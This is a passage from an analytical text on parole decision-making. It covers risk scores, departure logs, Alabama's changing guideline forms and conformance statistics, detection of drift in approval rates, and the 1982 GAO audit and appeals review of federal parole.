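Officials can also ignore a score almost entirely. Zoe Hilton and Janet Simmons (2001) studied an Ontario tribunal that decided whether psychiatric patients who had committed crimes could leave a maximum-security hospital. The tribunal mostly followed the senior clinician's advice, which was barely related to the patient's risk score, so the scores had little effect on who left. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an interview study of judges in four large American courts, found that they cited scores selectively to justify punitive conditions before trial.

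A 2011 law required New York's parole board to focus on rehabilitation and the chance of reoffending, and the board adopted a commercial risk score. Critics complained that it still refused low-risk prisoners because of their original crimes. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) tested the board's decisions against their own algorithm, which the board had never seen. They could not compare lenient and strict members because the data did not identify individual members. Even if it had, a board's most lenient member might approve only 40 percent of cases, which would leave no evidence of how the other 60 percent would behave if released.

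The algorithm was built from the records of 4,168 men released on parole between 2012 and 2015, and used 91 facts to predict arrests within three years. It was then tested on 6,784 men whom the board had refused parole but who later left prison when their sentences ended. It predicted their total arrests accurately but slightly underestimated arrests for violent felonies. A second test used a jump in the grant rate, from about 20 percent to 31 percent in 2017, which probably freed many people the board would previously have refused. This time the algorithm predicted violent crime accurately but slightly underestimated other arrests.

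The prisoners the board refused had about the same predicted risk as those it released. Laqueur and Copus allowed for error by supposing that everyone the board refused was twice as risky as predicted. Even then, they estimated that the board could have more than doubled its grant rate without raising the arrest rate among those released. Alternatively, it could have released the same number of people and roughly halved the arrest rate.

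If the board released twice as many people and the arrest rate stayed the same, there would still be about twice as many arrests among parolees. The refused men had also spent longer in prison before the researchers could observe them, and may have become safer in that time. The assumption of doubled risk allows for a considerable change of this kind. The study cannot show how many refusals were mistakes, because New York law also lets the board consider the seriousness of the crime. It does suggest that the board gave up a great deal of safety, or kept many low-risk people in prison, to serve aims other than safety.

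### What discretion can add

The best evidence for discretion comes from Georgia. Ilyana Kuziemko's *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (2013) compared release by a parole board with release on a date fixed by the sentence. A board decides later than the sentencing judge, so it can use what has happened since to hold the riskier prisoners longer. Prisoners who know this also have a reason to reform, because lower risk may bring earlier release.

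Kuziemko used a 1981 mass release in Georgia to test how well the parole board judged risk. The state freed hundreds of prisoners at once to relieve overcrowding, including some whom the board had intended to keep much longer than others. This made it possible to observe what happened when prisoners left earlier than the board had planned. Among prisoners who had served similar terms, those the board had planned to hold longer were more likely to return to prison.

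She tested the incentive using a later reform that required people convicted of certain offenses to serve at least 90 percent of their sentences, so good conduct could no longer bring their release forward by much. Compared with prisoners outside the reform, they then broke more prison rules, completed fewer programs and returned to prison more often after release.

This argument also depends on time in prison reducing reoffending, since otherwise a board gains less by holding risky people longer. Kuziemko found that it did in Georgia. Stevenson and Doleac's results from Virginia are consistent with this, though partly because people cannot commit crimes in the community while locked up. The Israeli parole data suggested the opposite for borderline cases.

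The incentive works only if prisoners can reduce their risk and the board rewards them for doing so. Boards differ on this. Caplan's *What Factors Affect Parole* reviews a Pennsylvania study of 743 cases in which conduct in prison was the most important predictor of release. It also describes interviews with prisoners whom a board had denied parole. They had expected good behavior and completed programs to earn them parole, but the board counted only misbehavior and failure to complete required treatment. In a New Jersey experiment, hearing officers gave the most weight to the type of crime, which a prisoner cannot change. Prisoners have much less reason to reform under such a board than they did in Georgia.

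Giving prisoners an incentive to improve does not require unrestricted discretion. Georgia's board used guidelines with a risk score, so Kuziemko's study mainly supports structured discretion over fixed terms. A rule that promised earlier release for completing a program could also motivate prisoners, perhaps more strongly, because they could count on the reward. Discretion is more useful for judging whether someone who completed the program has really changed. The incentive hardly applies in bail cases, since a defendant arrested the night before has no time to improve his record.

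Georgia's board and the best bail judges show that officials can add information to a score. Most of the bail judges added noise and had no reliable way to find that out. A gatekeeper who allows overrides therefore needs to keep records that can show which overrides help.

### Keeping a departure log

A departure log is a record of every case in which the decision differs from the recommendation. It should work as follows:

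1. The system records the recommendation in every case, so that officials cannot cite the score only when it supports them.
2. An official who departs picks the main reason from a short fixed list, or chooses "other" and explains it in writing. The official does this when making the decision, before anyone knows the outcome.
3. Staff count lenient and harsh departures separately.
4. Staff compare outcomes for each reason with the outcomes the score predicted.
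5. When one reason keeps recurring, the people responsible for the guideline decide whether to add it, reject it or leave it to case-by-case judgment.

In an invented example, a parole board decides 1,000 cases. Its guideline recommends release in 700 and refusal in 300. Members refuse 70 of the 700 and release 60 of the 300, which makes 130 departures and a conformance rate of 87 percent over all cases. The board releases 690 people, close to the 700 the guideline recommended, so no one could detect the departures from the grant rate alone. The federal Board's departures in early 1975 were also split almost evenly between the two directions.

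The scores predict that 30 percent of the people recommended for refusal would fail on parole. That prediction has to come from a sample that includes people the board did not choose to release, such as prisoners whose sentences had run out. The log shows the following for the 60 lenient departures:

| Reason for release | Cases | Failures predicted by the scores | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
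| Completed a treatment program | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Strong family support | 20 | 6 | 7 |
| Other, explained in writing | 10 | 3 | 4 |

Members who relied on treatment seem to have used relevant information that the score leaves out. If treatment made no difference, 4 or fewer failures in 30 cases would occur only about 3 percent of the time. The board should consider adding treatment to the guideline, then check whether the result holds in the next thousand cases, because a board that tests many reasons will find some that look good by luck. Members also cite family support repeatedly, but nothing in the log suggests that it helps identify safer prisoners. Twenty cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit, so for now the board might ask members for stronger evidence before they rely on family support.

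The 70 harsh departures are harder to assess because those prisoners stayed in prison. Suppose the board assigns cases at random, and the stricter half of its members refused 50 of their 350 recommended releases, while the lenient half refused 20 of 350. The stricter members released 300 people, of whom 30 failed, and the lenient members released 330, of whom 34 failed. The 30 additional releases came with 4 additional failures, a rate of 13 percent, which suggests that most of the stricter members' extra refusals were unnecessary.

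However, the margin of error on that 13 percent is about plus or minus 50 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 25,000 decisions. A small board could instead follow refused prisoners until they leave prison and compare their failures with the scores' predictions, as Laqueur and Copus did, though some prisoners will have changed in the meantime. If a second member independently decided a sample of these cases, the board could measure how much decisions vary between members, but not how accurate they are.

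Suppose, finally, that 40 of the 70 harsh departures cite the seriousness of the offense. The board cannot use outcomes to judge whether this is a good reason, because it concerns punishment, not risk. The board has to decide as a matter of policy how much seriousness should count, and write that into the guideline. If the guideline already includes seriousness, a member who cites it again is counting it twice. In that case, the board should list seriousness as an acceptable reason only when the member names a fact about the offense that the guideline leaves out.

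## Publishing criteria and tracking approval rates

A departure log lets a board check its own decisions. If the board also publishes its criteria and results, outsiders can check them too. Prisoners can find out before a hearing what will count for or against them, and lawyers and legislators can compare decisions with the rules. If the board becomes stricter without announcing it, anyone who follows the figures should notice. Alabama's records allow a detailed test of whether publication has these benefits, because the state publishes its parole scoring form, the share of applicants whose scores favor release, and the share the board releases.

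### Alabama's scoring form

Alabama's parole board has three members, and a separate agency, the Bureau of Pardons and Paroles, supervises parolees and publishes the board's statistics. In 2020 the board adopted a form that added up points against a prisoner in six categories. Alabama Daily News' *Amid legislative pressure, Alabama parole board proposes new release guidelines* (2025) lists them as the severity of the offense, the risk of reoffending, behavior in prison, participation in treatment programs, plans for life after release, and community support or opposition. The form recommended parole for a total of 7 or less and refusal for 8 or more. The board could depart from the recommendation without giving a reason.

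The grant rates below come from the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *June 2026 Monthly Statistical Report* (2026). Alabama's fiscal year begins in October.

| Fiscal year | Decisions | Grant rate | Share the form recommended for release | Conformance rate as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6,993 | 53% | – | – |
| 2019 | 4,446 | 31% | – | – |
| 2020 | 2,708 | 20% | 71% (May–July) | 48% (May–July) |
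| 2021 | 4,232 | 15% | 76% | 39% |
| 2022 | 4,002 | 10% | – | – |
| 2023 | 3,791 | 8% | about 80% | 12% |
| 2024 | 2,786 | 20% | 75–90% | – |
| 2025 | 2,562 | 23% | 79% | 29% |
| 2026, to June | 2,214 | 21% | 13% (new form) | 87% (new form) |

The first conformance figures come from the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guideline Conformance Rate by Month* (2020). The Bureau's table lists 10 percent as the grant rate for 2022, though news reports sometimes give it as the rate for 2023.

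The grant rate was already falling when the board adopted the form, and it kept falling after publication. In March 2023 the board released 2 percent of applicants, while the form favored release for 82 percent, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *former pardons and parole chair discusses the declining parole rate* (2023). On two days that August, the board heard 46 cases and denied them all.

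The form could easily have misled an applicant who used it to prepare. The Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *September 2021 Monthly Statistical Report* (2021) shows that the board released 10 percent of low-risk applicants that year and 25 percent of moderate-risk applicants. Low-risk prisoners may have committed worse crimes on average, which could explain part of the difference, but the form already accounted for severity. In September 2025 the form recommended release for all 65 low-risk applicants, and the board released 24 of them.

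Other influences were harder to see in the published totals. The ACLU of Alabama, a civil liberties group, sent observers to 267 hearings in 2023 to collect information that the state did not make easily available, as it explained in *New Report Exposes Parole Board Behavior and Outcomes* (2023). *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes* (Holmes, 2026) reports a later ACLU analysis, which found that opposition at the hearing sharply reduced an applicant's chances. Applicants could not answer that opposition in person because Alabama does not let them speak at their own hearings.

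Publication was more useful to legislators. In October 2024 a committee questioned the board's chair, Leigh Gwathney, about the low release rates and information it had requested months earlier (Alabama Public Radio, 2024). Gwathney said she did not know who had set the guidelines or why they had chosen them. State law required a review every three years, and when a representative told her the board was about two years late, she answered "Fair enough" (Hrynkiw, *Ala. parole board accepts new guidelines, will allow inmates to submit videos*).

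Bills to reform the board failed in 2025, but Senator Clyde Chambliss amended the state budget to make part of the board's funding conditional on revised guidelines. The board proposed new guidelines within weeks, but the condition did not require the board to follow them.

### Why Alabama's conformance rate rose

The Alabama Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Form ABPP-2* (2025) took effect on September 14, 2025. It recommends release for scores up to 5 and refusal for scores of 9 or more, and treats scores from 6 to 8 as neutral. It also adds more points than the old form for many crimes. A low-severity offense now adds 1 point instead of none. A new "very high" class, which includes sex offenses and felonies that injured someone, adds 4, while the old form's top class added 2. Suppose a man has 4 points from other categories and injured someone in a robbery that the old form rated as high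 severity. His total rises from 6 to 8, and the form no longer recommends his release.

In *Alabama Parole Board Releases Revised Guidelines* (2025), the board said it revised its guidelines to better capture sexual and violent crimes. The board also added credit for education completed in prison.

The Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *September 2025 Monthly Statistical Report* (2025) still used the old form, which recommended release for 144 of 182 applicants (79 percent). The board released 53, and the Bureau reported a conformance rate of 37 percent. In the Bureau's *October 2025 Monthly Statistical Report* (2025), the new form recommended release for 6 percent of 309 applicants, and the board released 54. The Bureau renamed its measure the "concurrence rate" and reported it as 90 percent.

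Part of this jump comes from how the Bureau calculated the rate. Both reports define the measure as the share of cases in which the board's decision matched the recommendation, but the September figures do not fit that definition. That month ten applicants had made no reasonable effort to complete programs. The form recommended refusing eight of them, and the board refused all ten. The decisions matched in eight of the ten cases, but the Bureau reported 0 percent conformance. It evidently divided the number released (none) by the number recommended for release (two). The same formula gives the overall figure of 37 percent (53 divided by 144).

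In 2021 the Bureau also counted matching refusals, so the 39 percent for that year is not comparable with the 29 percent for 2025. The 2025 formula would give 20 percent for 2021. It would give about 160 percent for the first nine months of fiscal 2026, because the board released more people than the new form recommended.

The October measure counts refusals that match a recommendation but apparently leaves out neutral cases. The Bureau reports that the board followed 94 percent of recommendations to refuse. If the measure had counted every applicant not recommended for release as a recommended refusal, 94 percent would be about 273 people, but the board refused only 255.

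A simple limit shows how much the form itself matters. If a form recommends releasing 79 applicants out of 100 and the board releases 23, at least 56 recommended applicants must stay in prison. The decisions can then match in at most 44 cases. In general:

highest possible conformance = 100 − the gap between the recommended and actual release rates, in percentage points

From October 2025 to June 2026 the board released 21 percent of applicants. If the old form had still favored 79 percent of them, conformance with its recommendations could not have exceeded 42 percent. The reported 87 percent was therefore possible only because the recommendations changed.

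The change in applicants does not explain the drop in release recommendations. The share who had committed violent offenses rose from 52 percent in September to 66 percent in October. In September, the old form recommended release for 74 percent of violent offenders and 85 percent of others. At those rates, it would have recommended release for 78 percent of the October applicants, but the new form recommended release for 6 percent.

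The board's decisions changed in the wrong direction to account for the rise. It released 30 percent of applicants from July to September and 16 percent from October to December. The monthly rate then recovered, reaching 31 percent in May 2026. The stricter form may have contributed to the temporary drop, but the board also often refused the few people recommended for release. It followed 62 percent of recommendations to release in October and about 40 percent in November, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama parole grant rate remains low in November report* (2025).

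Alabama has since replaced the form again to comply with the Alabama Legislature's *HB86*, which requires the board to give its reasons to the prisoner, the victim or any other interested party who asks in writing. The law took effect on October 1, 2026, and leaves the decision to the board's "complete discretion". The new form, the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *Form ABPP-2* (2026), was unchanged after public comment and took effect in September.

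The latest grant rate predates that change. ALPRP's *Alabama Corrections Data & Accountability* (2026), an unofficial dashboard that draws on the Bureau's reports, gives 560 releases in 2,752 hearings from October 2025 through August 2026, or 20.3 percent. Conformance figures for the coming year will be based on yet another form. The Bureau could keep them comparable with earlier figures by scoring a sample of applicants on both the old and new forms.

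### Detecting drift

Approval rates drift when they change for reasons other than changes in the cases or the written rules. The overall approval rate alone cannot show drift, because it will fall if more applicants have committed serious crimes, even if the board treats each kind of case as before. The usual remedy is to divide cases into classes, calculate the approval rate for each class, and average those rates, keeping each class's weight the same in every period.

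The Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *Yearly Totals Parole Decision Outcomes & Guideline Conformance* (2020) gives approval rates by offense severity for fiscal 2019 and for fiscal 2020 up to July. The Bureau's 2021 report adds full-year rates for 2020 and 2021, and its 2021 case counts can serve as the fixed mix of cases.

| Severity of offense | Cases in the fixed mix | 2019 | 2020, to July | 2020, full year | 2021 |
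|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 773 | 43% | 26% | 31% | 41% |
| Moderate | 616 | 35% | 18% | 26% | 31% |
| High | 2,784 | 22% | 11% | 12% | 5% |
| All, at the fixed mix | 4,173 | 27.8% | 14.8% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

For 2019 the calculation is:

(773 × 0.43 + 616 × 0.35 + 2,784 × 0.22) ÷ 4,173 = 0.278

If the mix of classes among applicants had stayed the same, the grant rate would have fallen by 13 points between 2019 and the first part of 2020. The rate fell in every class, so a change in the mix cannot explain the whole decline.

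A class's approval rate could also fall without any change in policy if its mix of applicants changed, for example if the high-severity class came to contain more murderers and fewer armed robbers. But a gradual shift of this kind fits the timing poorly. In November 2019 the board released 18 percent of low-severity applicants, 5 percent of moderate-severity applicants and 2 percent of high-severity applicants. By July 2020 those rates had risen to 39, 19 and 16 percent.

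Between 2020 and 2021, the board became more lenient in the low and moderate classes and much stricter in the high one, which makes the overall change harder to summarize. At the table's fixed mix of classes, the overall approval rate fell by about 2 points. If each class had counted equally, it would have risen from 23 to about 26 percent. When classes move in opposite directions, analysts should report each class separately, since any single figure depends on the weights they choose.

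A change in the mix of cases can also look like drift. The grant rate fell from 23 percent in fiscal 2025 to 17 percent in October 2025, but violent offenses rose from 48 to 66 percent of cases. With the fiscal 2025 mix, the October rate would have been 22 percent, so the change in mix accounts for most of the decline. The result also depends on the baseline. The board released 16 percent of violent offenders and 44 percent of others in September 2025, compared with 9 and 34 percent in October, so a comparison of those two months would suggest that it had become stricter with both groups. Analysts should therefore choose the baseline before they see the result.

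Monthly rates also vary by chance. The rate in April 2025 was 15 percent, down from 18 percent in March, and the drop was the headline of Alabama Daily News' *Alabama's parole grant rate dips to lowest level in nearly two years* (2025). With 271 and 213 hearings in those months, chance would be an unlikely explanation only for a gap of about 7 points or more.

A scoring form can also show whether applicants have become less suitable for release, but only while its questions and cut-offs stay the same. In 2021, 76 percent of applicants received a recommendation for release under Alabama's old form, and in 2023 about 80 percent did. The grant rate fell from 15 to 8 percent over the same period, even though applicants had not become less suitable by the board's own published criteria.

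Outsiders can also use the form to compare groups of applicants. In fiscal 2025 the board released 26 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants. The Bureau's figures imply that the form recommended release for about 81 percent of the white applicants and 78 percent of the Black applicants. Differences in the form's recommendations therefore explain little of the gap in release rates, although the board may have relied on facts that the form leaves out.

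### What other states publish

Outsiders cannot check whether officials follow published criteria unless officials also publish the results. Wang (2025) had to file a records request to compare West Virginia's decisions with its public guidelines.

Grant rates are hard to interpret without the number of hearings. Wang found that Georgia held 22 percent fewer parole hearings in 2024 than in 2019 and paroled 42 percent fewer people. If the grant rate had stayed the same, the number paroled would have fallen by only 22 percent. The larger drop means that the grant rate fell by about a quarter, to a record low of 28 percent.

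Virginia publishes the reasons for its parole decisions. The Virginia Parole Board's *Annual Consideration/Reason Statistics* (2025) reports that the board considered 326 prisoners in January 2025 and paroled one. The eight reasons listed for granting parole that month must therefore all describe the same person. They include excellent adjustment in prison, a stable release plan and no infractions for at least 24 months. A refused prisoner cannot tell from the list how many of the other 325 also had clean records and stable plans. Prisoners can change neither of the leading reasons for refusal, which were the seriousness of the offense and the view that release would diminish that seriousness.

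The equivalent report for 2023, the Virginia Parole Board's *Annual Consideration/Reason Statistics* (2023), shows 6 grants among 234 prisoners that January. The rate fell from 2.6 percent to 0.3 percent, but two months with only seven grants between them are weak evidence of a trend.

Oklahoma and Texas publish the voting records of individual board members, which can reveal inconsistency within a board, especially where every member votes on the same cases. The Oklahoma Pardon and Parole Board's *Voting for September 2023* (2023) shows that, at the first stage of review, one member voted yes in 9 of 120 violent cases and another in 18 of the same cases. One month of votes does not show whether the gap would last. Texas also reports approvals by guideline level, which shows whether the board follows or departs from its scores at particular levels of risk.

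Colorado counts how often its parole board departs from the guidelines in each direction. In fiscal 2023, the board released 151 people whom the guidelines recommended keeping in prison and kept 934 whom the guidelines recommended releasing, according to the Colorado Division of Criminal Justice's *Colorado State Board of Parole Decisions*. About 86 percent of these departures were decisions to keep someone in prison.

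### Why approval rates change

Alabama's figures for 2025 are unusually good evidence that a parole board's membership affects its approval rate. Governor Kay Ivey did not reappoint Gwathney, and Hal Nash, a former sheriff's deputy, replaced her in July. The board released 17 percent of applicants from April to June and 30 percent from July to September. The form had not yet changed, and it recommended release for about 77 percent of applicants in the first period and 78 percent in the second. Each period had more than 600 hearings, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Political pressure may have contributed, but lawmakers had been criticizing the board since the previous autumn and the rate had stayed low.

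People would not have predicted the difference from their public statements. Gwathney defended the 8 percent grant rate by saying that statistics did not drive the board. Nash told reporters much the same thing: "The board does not deal in percentages and numbers" (Alabama Daily News, *New pardons and paroles board chair focused on team building*, 2025). Applicants and legislators could learn more about the change in practice from the monthly figures than from the chair's description of it.

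A notorious crime probably helped start Alabama's earlier decline. In July 2018, a man on parole killed three people in Guntersville. The largest one-year fall in the grant rate, from 53 to 31 percent, came in the fiscal year that began less than three months later. The Legislature reformed the parole system in 2019, and Gwathney became chair. These events came too close together for annual figures to separate their effects. The same problem arises in Louisiana, where the law and most of the board's members changed within the two years that Verite News examined.

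Cam Ward, who directs Alabama's Bureau, argues instead that sentencing reforms have kept many less serious offenders out of prison, leaving the board with harder cases, and that a grant rate of 28 to 30 percent is now about right. This could explain why the rate has not returned to 53 percent, but not why it fell to 8 percent in 2023 and then more than doubled in a year. The board's grant rate was also well below Ward's range in every year from 2020 to 2025.

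A shortage of prison programs can prevent applicants from qualifying for parole, but it cannot account for most of the Alabama board's refusals in fiscal 2025. Carla Crowder, who runs the advocacy group Alabama Appleseed, told Alabama Daily News that the state's prisons offer too few programs and almost no help in finding a job. Yet the Bureau recorded that 2,301 of the year's 2,562 applicants had completed their required programs or made a reasonable effort, and the board refused 75 percent of them. Better programs might still make prisoners safer.

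California's grant rate has fallen more gradually, from 39 percent in 2018 to below 25 percent in 2025. Experts interviewed for CalMatters' *Many California prisoners get a second chance* (2026) named several causes, including the growing share of older applicants. People aged 60 and over accounted for 19 percent of hearings in 2013 and 32 percent now. Many of these older applicants began life sentences with little hope of parole, in prisons with few programs, and now struggle to explain how they have changed.

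That change can explain only part of the decline. Even if the board had refused every applicant over 60 and treated younger ones as before, the fall in younger applicants from 81 to 68 percent of the total would have lowered the grant rate only from 39 to 33 percent. The remaining drop of at least 8 points would need another cause. California also extended parole eligibility to more people who had committed their crimes when young and to more older prisoners, and some of these new applicants may have been weaker candidates.

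Local explanations also have to fit the pattern across states. In Wang's comparison, grant rates fell in 21 states between 2019 and 2023 or 2024 and rose in seven. Wang suggests that boards short of members or staff may hold fewer hearings and rush decisions, and that rushed decisions are likely to be refusals because approvals carry more political risk. If so, workload may explain part of what looks like a change of policy. Boards could test this by publishing the number of vacancies and the time spent on each case.

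None of these comparisons directly tests publication. A direct test would need similar boards, some with public criteria and some with secret ones, or a board that published its criteria without changing anything else. Alabama adopted and published its form during a period of new laws and new members, so its record cannot show what would have happened if the form had stayed secret. The Philadelphia bail experiment had a comparison group, but it varied whether judges used guidelines, not whether the public could read them. The state records support only the narrower conclusion that publication can expose drift when a board releases enough detail, and that the drift can continue for years after it becomes public.

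### Whether applicants will game published criteria

One objection to publishing criteria is that applicants will learn to satisfy them without becoming safer. How serious this is depends on what the criteria measure. Prisoners cannot change their past convictions, for example. On the federal salient factor score, the only items they could change from prison were schooling and plans to live with family, together worth 2 of the 11 points.

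Many criteria are useful partly because prisoners respond to them. Alabama's 2025 form gives credit for completing a trade program or earning a high school equivalency certificate. A prisoner who studies only to earn parole still gains the qualification. Kuziemko's Georgia study suggests that the prospect of earlier release motivates prisoners. Keeping the criteria secret would weaken that incentive, because prisoners cannot work toward a standard they do not know.

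Criteria that applicants can meet with little effort are a bigger problem. A prisoner can rehearse remorse, promise to live with relatives or sign up for a course without learning anything. Suppose 50 of 100 prisoners complete a program, and 20 percent of them fail on parole, compared with 40 percent of the other 50. After the board publishes the criterion, 25 of those others attend the program just for the credit and remain as risky as before. Now 20 of the 75 people who complete the program fail on parole, or 27 percent. Completion still predicts a lower failure rate, but the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 13.

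A board can look for this effect by comparing failure rates before and after publication. If more prisoners complete the program and their failure rate stays at 20 percent, the additional participants may have become safer. If the rate rises, the board can require better evidence, such as a test of what the prisoner learned, or give the criterion less weight. For promises about housing or work, staff can call the relative or employer. The board can publish what it will check without disclosing how it investigates suspected fraud.

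Lawyers who regularly appear before a parole board can work out its unpublished criteria, so secrecy mainly disadvantages people who have no lawyer. In Alabama, some lawyers who knew the board's practices recorded videos of their clients for hearings that the clients could not attend. Prisoners without a lawyer to bring a laptop into the prison could not do this. The board has since announced a process for accepting recorded videos from all applicants.

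Officials can also game published measures, and they have more control over them than applicants do. A board under pressure to raise its conformance rate can change its decisions, its guidelines or the formula. Alabama's board gave a reason for its new form, and the figures don't prove that it wanted to improve its statistics. To make such changes easy to detect, a board can publish four counts for each period: how many people recommended for release were released and how many were refused, and the same two counts for people recommended for refusal. If the form has a neutral category, the board should add the same two counts for neutral cases. Anyone could then recalculate the conformance rate using a single formula.

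## Outside review by auditors, appeal bodies and courts

Published counts show how often a board followed its guidelines, but not whether its officials applied them to the right facts. If an examiner misreads a file and gets the score wrong, the decision can still count as following the guidelines. Someone other than the first decision maker has to review the file to find such mistakes. An auditor can estimate from a sample how common errors are, but usually cannot change a decision. An appeal body can change decisions, but it reviews only contested ones. A court mainly checks whether the board used a lawful test and a fair procedure.

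### The 1982 audit of federal parole

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined federal parole between June 1979 and March 1981. By then the federal Board had become the United States Parole Commission, and its guideline grid had been in national use for more than five years. Two hearing examiners interviewed each prisoner and recommended a decision, which one of five regional commissioners then approved or changed.

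GAO's *Federal Parole Practices* (1982) describes a test in which 35 examiners worked alone on the same 30 files, with the names and original decisions removed. Each rated the severity of the offense and calculated the salient factor score. On one file, 21 examiners rated the offense very high, 2 rated it high and 11 moderate, while one declined because the file contained too little information. Two examiners picked at random from the 34 who gave a rating would have disagreed 53 percent of the time. For a prisoner with a fair prognosis, the grid's recommended range at the time was 48 to 60 months for a very high rating and 18 to 24 for a moderate one. But on another file nearly every examiner arrived at the same range, 34 to 44 months.

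Some of the disagreement came from the Commission's manual. Prisoners lost a point for car theft, for example, but the manual did not specify whether a pickup truck counted as a car. Examiners could give a housewife the point for steady employment but had to guess whether a man who kept house qualified too.

The auditors also drew a random sample of 342 real cases from 1,069 in ten court districts. They found errors in 182 (53 percent), and in 125 of those the errors could have affected time in prison. One prisoner, whom GAO calls Patty, had manufactured methamphetamine. The examiners rated her offense as high and gave her a score of 6, which put her range at 20 to 26 months, and they recommended release after 24. According to the auditors, she had not earned her point for employment and her offense should have been rated at least very high. The correct range was 48 to 60 months, although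 her sentence would have required her release after 37.

The regional offices were supposed to catch such mistakes but had corrected only 11 of the 182 cases. Some cases contained more than one error.

| Type of error | Found by auditors | Corrected by regional office |
|---|---|---|
| Score miscalculated, no effect on parole | 63 | 1 |
| Score miscalculated, parole affected | 48 | 1 |
| Wrong severity rating | 49 | 5 |
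| Mitigating or aggravating facts overlooked | 28 | 4 |
| Too little information to decide | 30 | 0 |

Regional reviewers tended to check whether the recommended term was reasonable given the examiners' ratings. This check cannot catch a wrong rating, because the term will usually fit that rating. Patty's 24 months looked normal for a range of 20 to 26 months.

Having two examiners at each hearing did not help much either. The Commission's records showed that the two examiners rarely disagreed, but in 191 of the 290 hearings the auditors watched, the second examiner had not looked at the file.

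Even a careful examiner could not have applied the guidelines properly in many cases. To rate the offense, the Commission relied on the presentence report that probation officers write for the judge. In 144 of the 342 cases, or 42 percent, this report lacked the necessary details. One report described the theft of a trailer containing 371 color television sets but omitted their value, on which the severity rating depended. The probation officer could have obtained the figure from the FBI. Prosecutors were also supposed to send the Commission information about the offense, but had done so in only 53 cases.

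### Why a second study found more agreement

Two members of the Commission's staff, James Beck and Peter Hoffman, reached a more favorable result in *Reliability in Guideline Application* (Federal Probation, 1985). They examined 100 initial hearings from August and September 1982, 20 from each region. With the examiners' scoring sealed in the file, two researchers scored each case independently and settled any differences before opening the sealed pages.

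The researchers and the examiners agreed on the severity rating in 92 percent of cases, the prognosis band in 95 percent, and the final guideline range in 86 percent. Unclear rules caused six of the eight disagreements about severity, while the examiners' own mistakes caused all five disagreements about prognosis. Of the 14 cases with different ranges, only three clearly warranted a significantly different decision. In six others, the prisoner's sentence required release before the bottom of the researchers' range, so the mistake made no difference.

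The 53 percent and 14 percent error rates measure different things. GAO's 53 percent includes miscalculated scores that had no effect on parole and cases in which the examiners should have asked for more information. The 125 cases (37 percent) in which GAO found errors that may have affected time served are a fairer comparison with the 14 percent, though still not an exact one.

The exercise with 30 files is harder to compare because GAO did not choose them at random. Beck and Hoffman wrote that, according to two GAO field workers, GAO had deliberately chosen the most difficult cases. GAO maintained that its staff had not known beforehand whether the files contained adequate information. The examiners also worked alone, whereas a real decision came from a panel that had met the prisoner. GAO had a good reply to this, since its observers had seen that the second examiner usually contributed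 little.

Some of the improvement may have been real. In August 1981, before the hearings in the later study, the Commission changed or dropped salient factor score items that its own research had found unreliable. It had also decided to have examiners study files before traveling to the prison.

But the later study could not detect errors caused by information missing from the file. Its researchers read the same file as the examiners, so if the file omitted the value of the stolen televisions, everyone might make the same wrong guess and count as agreeing. GAO's auditors sometimes checked the prosecutor's records and found facts that the Commission had never received. Beck and Hoffman's 86 percent is therefore probably the better estimate of how consistently trained staff applied the rules to a given file, while the audit is better evidence of how often the file was inadequate.

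GAO later recorded that the Commission had clarified its guidelines, but the Commission never built the proposed quality control system. The 1984 law that phased out federal parole also abolished the Commission, so GAO closed the recommendation as no longer valid.

### An appeals board without a standard

A federal prisoner could appeal first to the regional commissioner who had made the decision, and then to the National Appeals Board, which consisted of three other commissioners. Regional commissioners left the decision unchanged in 91 percent of the 23,755 appeals they handled between fiscal years 1975 and 1980. The Board changed a larger share of the decisions appealed to it, 12.8 percent in fiscal 1977 and about 27 percent over the next three years.

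GAO examined 200 of these appeals. The Appeals Board had reversed the regional commissioner in about 60 percent of them. The auditors found no evidence that the regional commissioners had misapplied the guidelines or used unsound judgment in the reversed cases. That conclusion was a little too broad, because the same report describes a mail fraud case in which the regional office used the wrong range and the Appeals Board then mistakenly applied the guidelines for young offenders. The Board set a release date six months before the prisoner was legally eligible for parole.

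A decision can be free of error and still be inconsistent with others. The region had made a prisoner whom GAO calls Jack serve about twice the top of his guideline range. The Appeals Board reduced his term to 22 months, the top of the range. One might want a national body to make this kind of correction, but the Board's reason was much less satisfactory. A member noted that Jack had last been paroled in 1973 and had stayed out of trouble for five years, but the file listed a burglary in 1974 and another release on parole in 1977. In a different case, a member set a release date almost three years earlier than the region's and gave the reason as "9 years enough".

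The commissioners never agreed on what the Appeals Board was for. One proposal would have had the board settle differences between regions and correct decisions that broke an existing rule. Another would have required all three members to agree before reversing a decision. Without an agreed standard of review (a rule about how wrong a decision must be before a reviewer may change it), each member could decide the case again.

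Review on appeal can add noise even when the first decisions are consistent. Suppose a region gives every prisoner in a group of similar cases 24 months. They all appeal, and the reviewer takes 8 months off the terms of 27 percent of them, for reasons unrelated to any real difference between the cases. The review lowers the average to about 22 months and raises the standard deviation from zero to 3.6 months.

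Pennsylvania's parole board seemed to have the opposite problem. A single interviewer met the prisoner and made a recommendation, which other board members then had to approve. They usually passed the folder from desk to desk for signatures. *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* (Carroll, Wiener and colleagues, 1982) found that the final decision matched the interviewer's recommendation in 98 percent of 250 pilot cases. In 743 later cases, where the interviewer was always a board member, the other members changed one recommendation.

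The contrast between 27 percent and 2 percent exaggerates the difference between the two systems, because Pennsylvania's members reviewed every case while the federal Appeals Board reviewed only those that prisoners contested. In fiscal 1980, the Board reversed 792 decisions and examiners held about 16,400 prison hearings, which is roughly 5 reversals for every 100 hearings.

The agreement in Pennsylvania also did not mean that the interviewers were right. Carroll and colleagues followed 838 released prisoners for a year and found that the interviewers' predictions were virtually unrelated to what happened. A statistical score did better. The test was somewhat unfair to the interviewers because it left out the prisoners they had kept in prison. Still, the interviewers' colleagues approved almost every recommendation, so they were not making up for weak predictions. A low reversal rate alone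 cannot show whether the first decisions are good or the reviewers hardly look at them.

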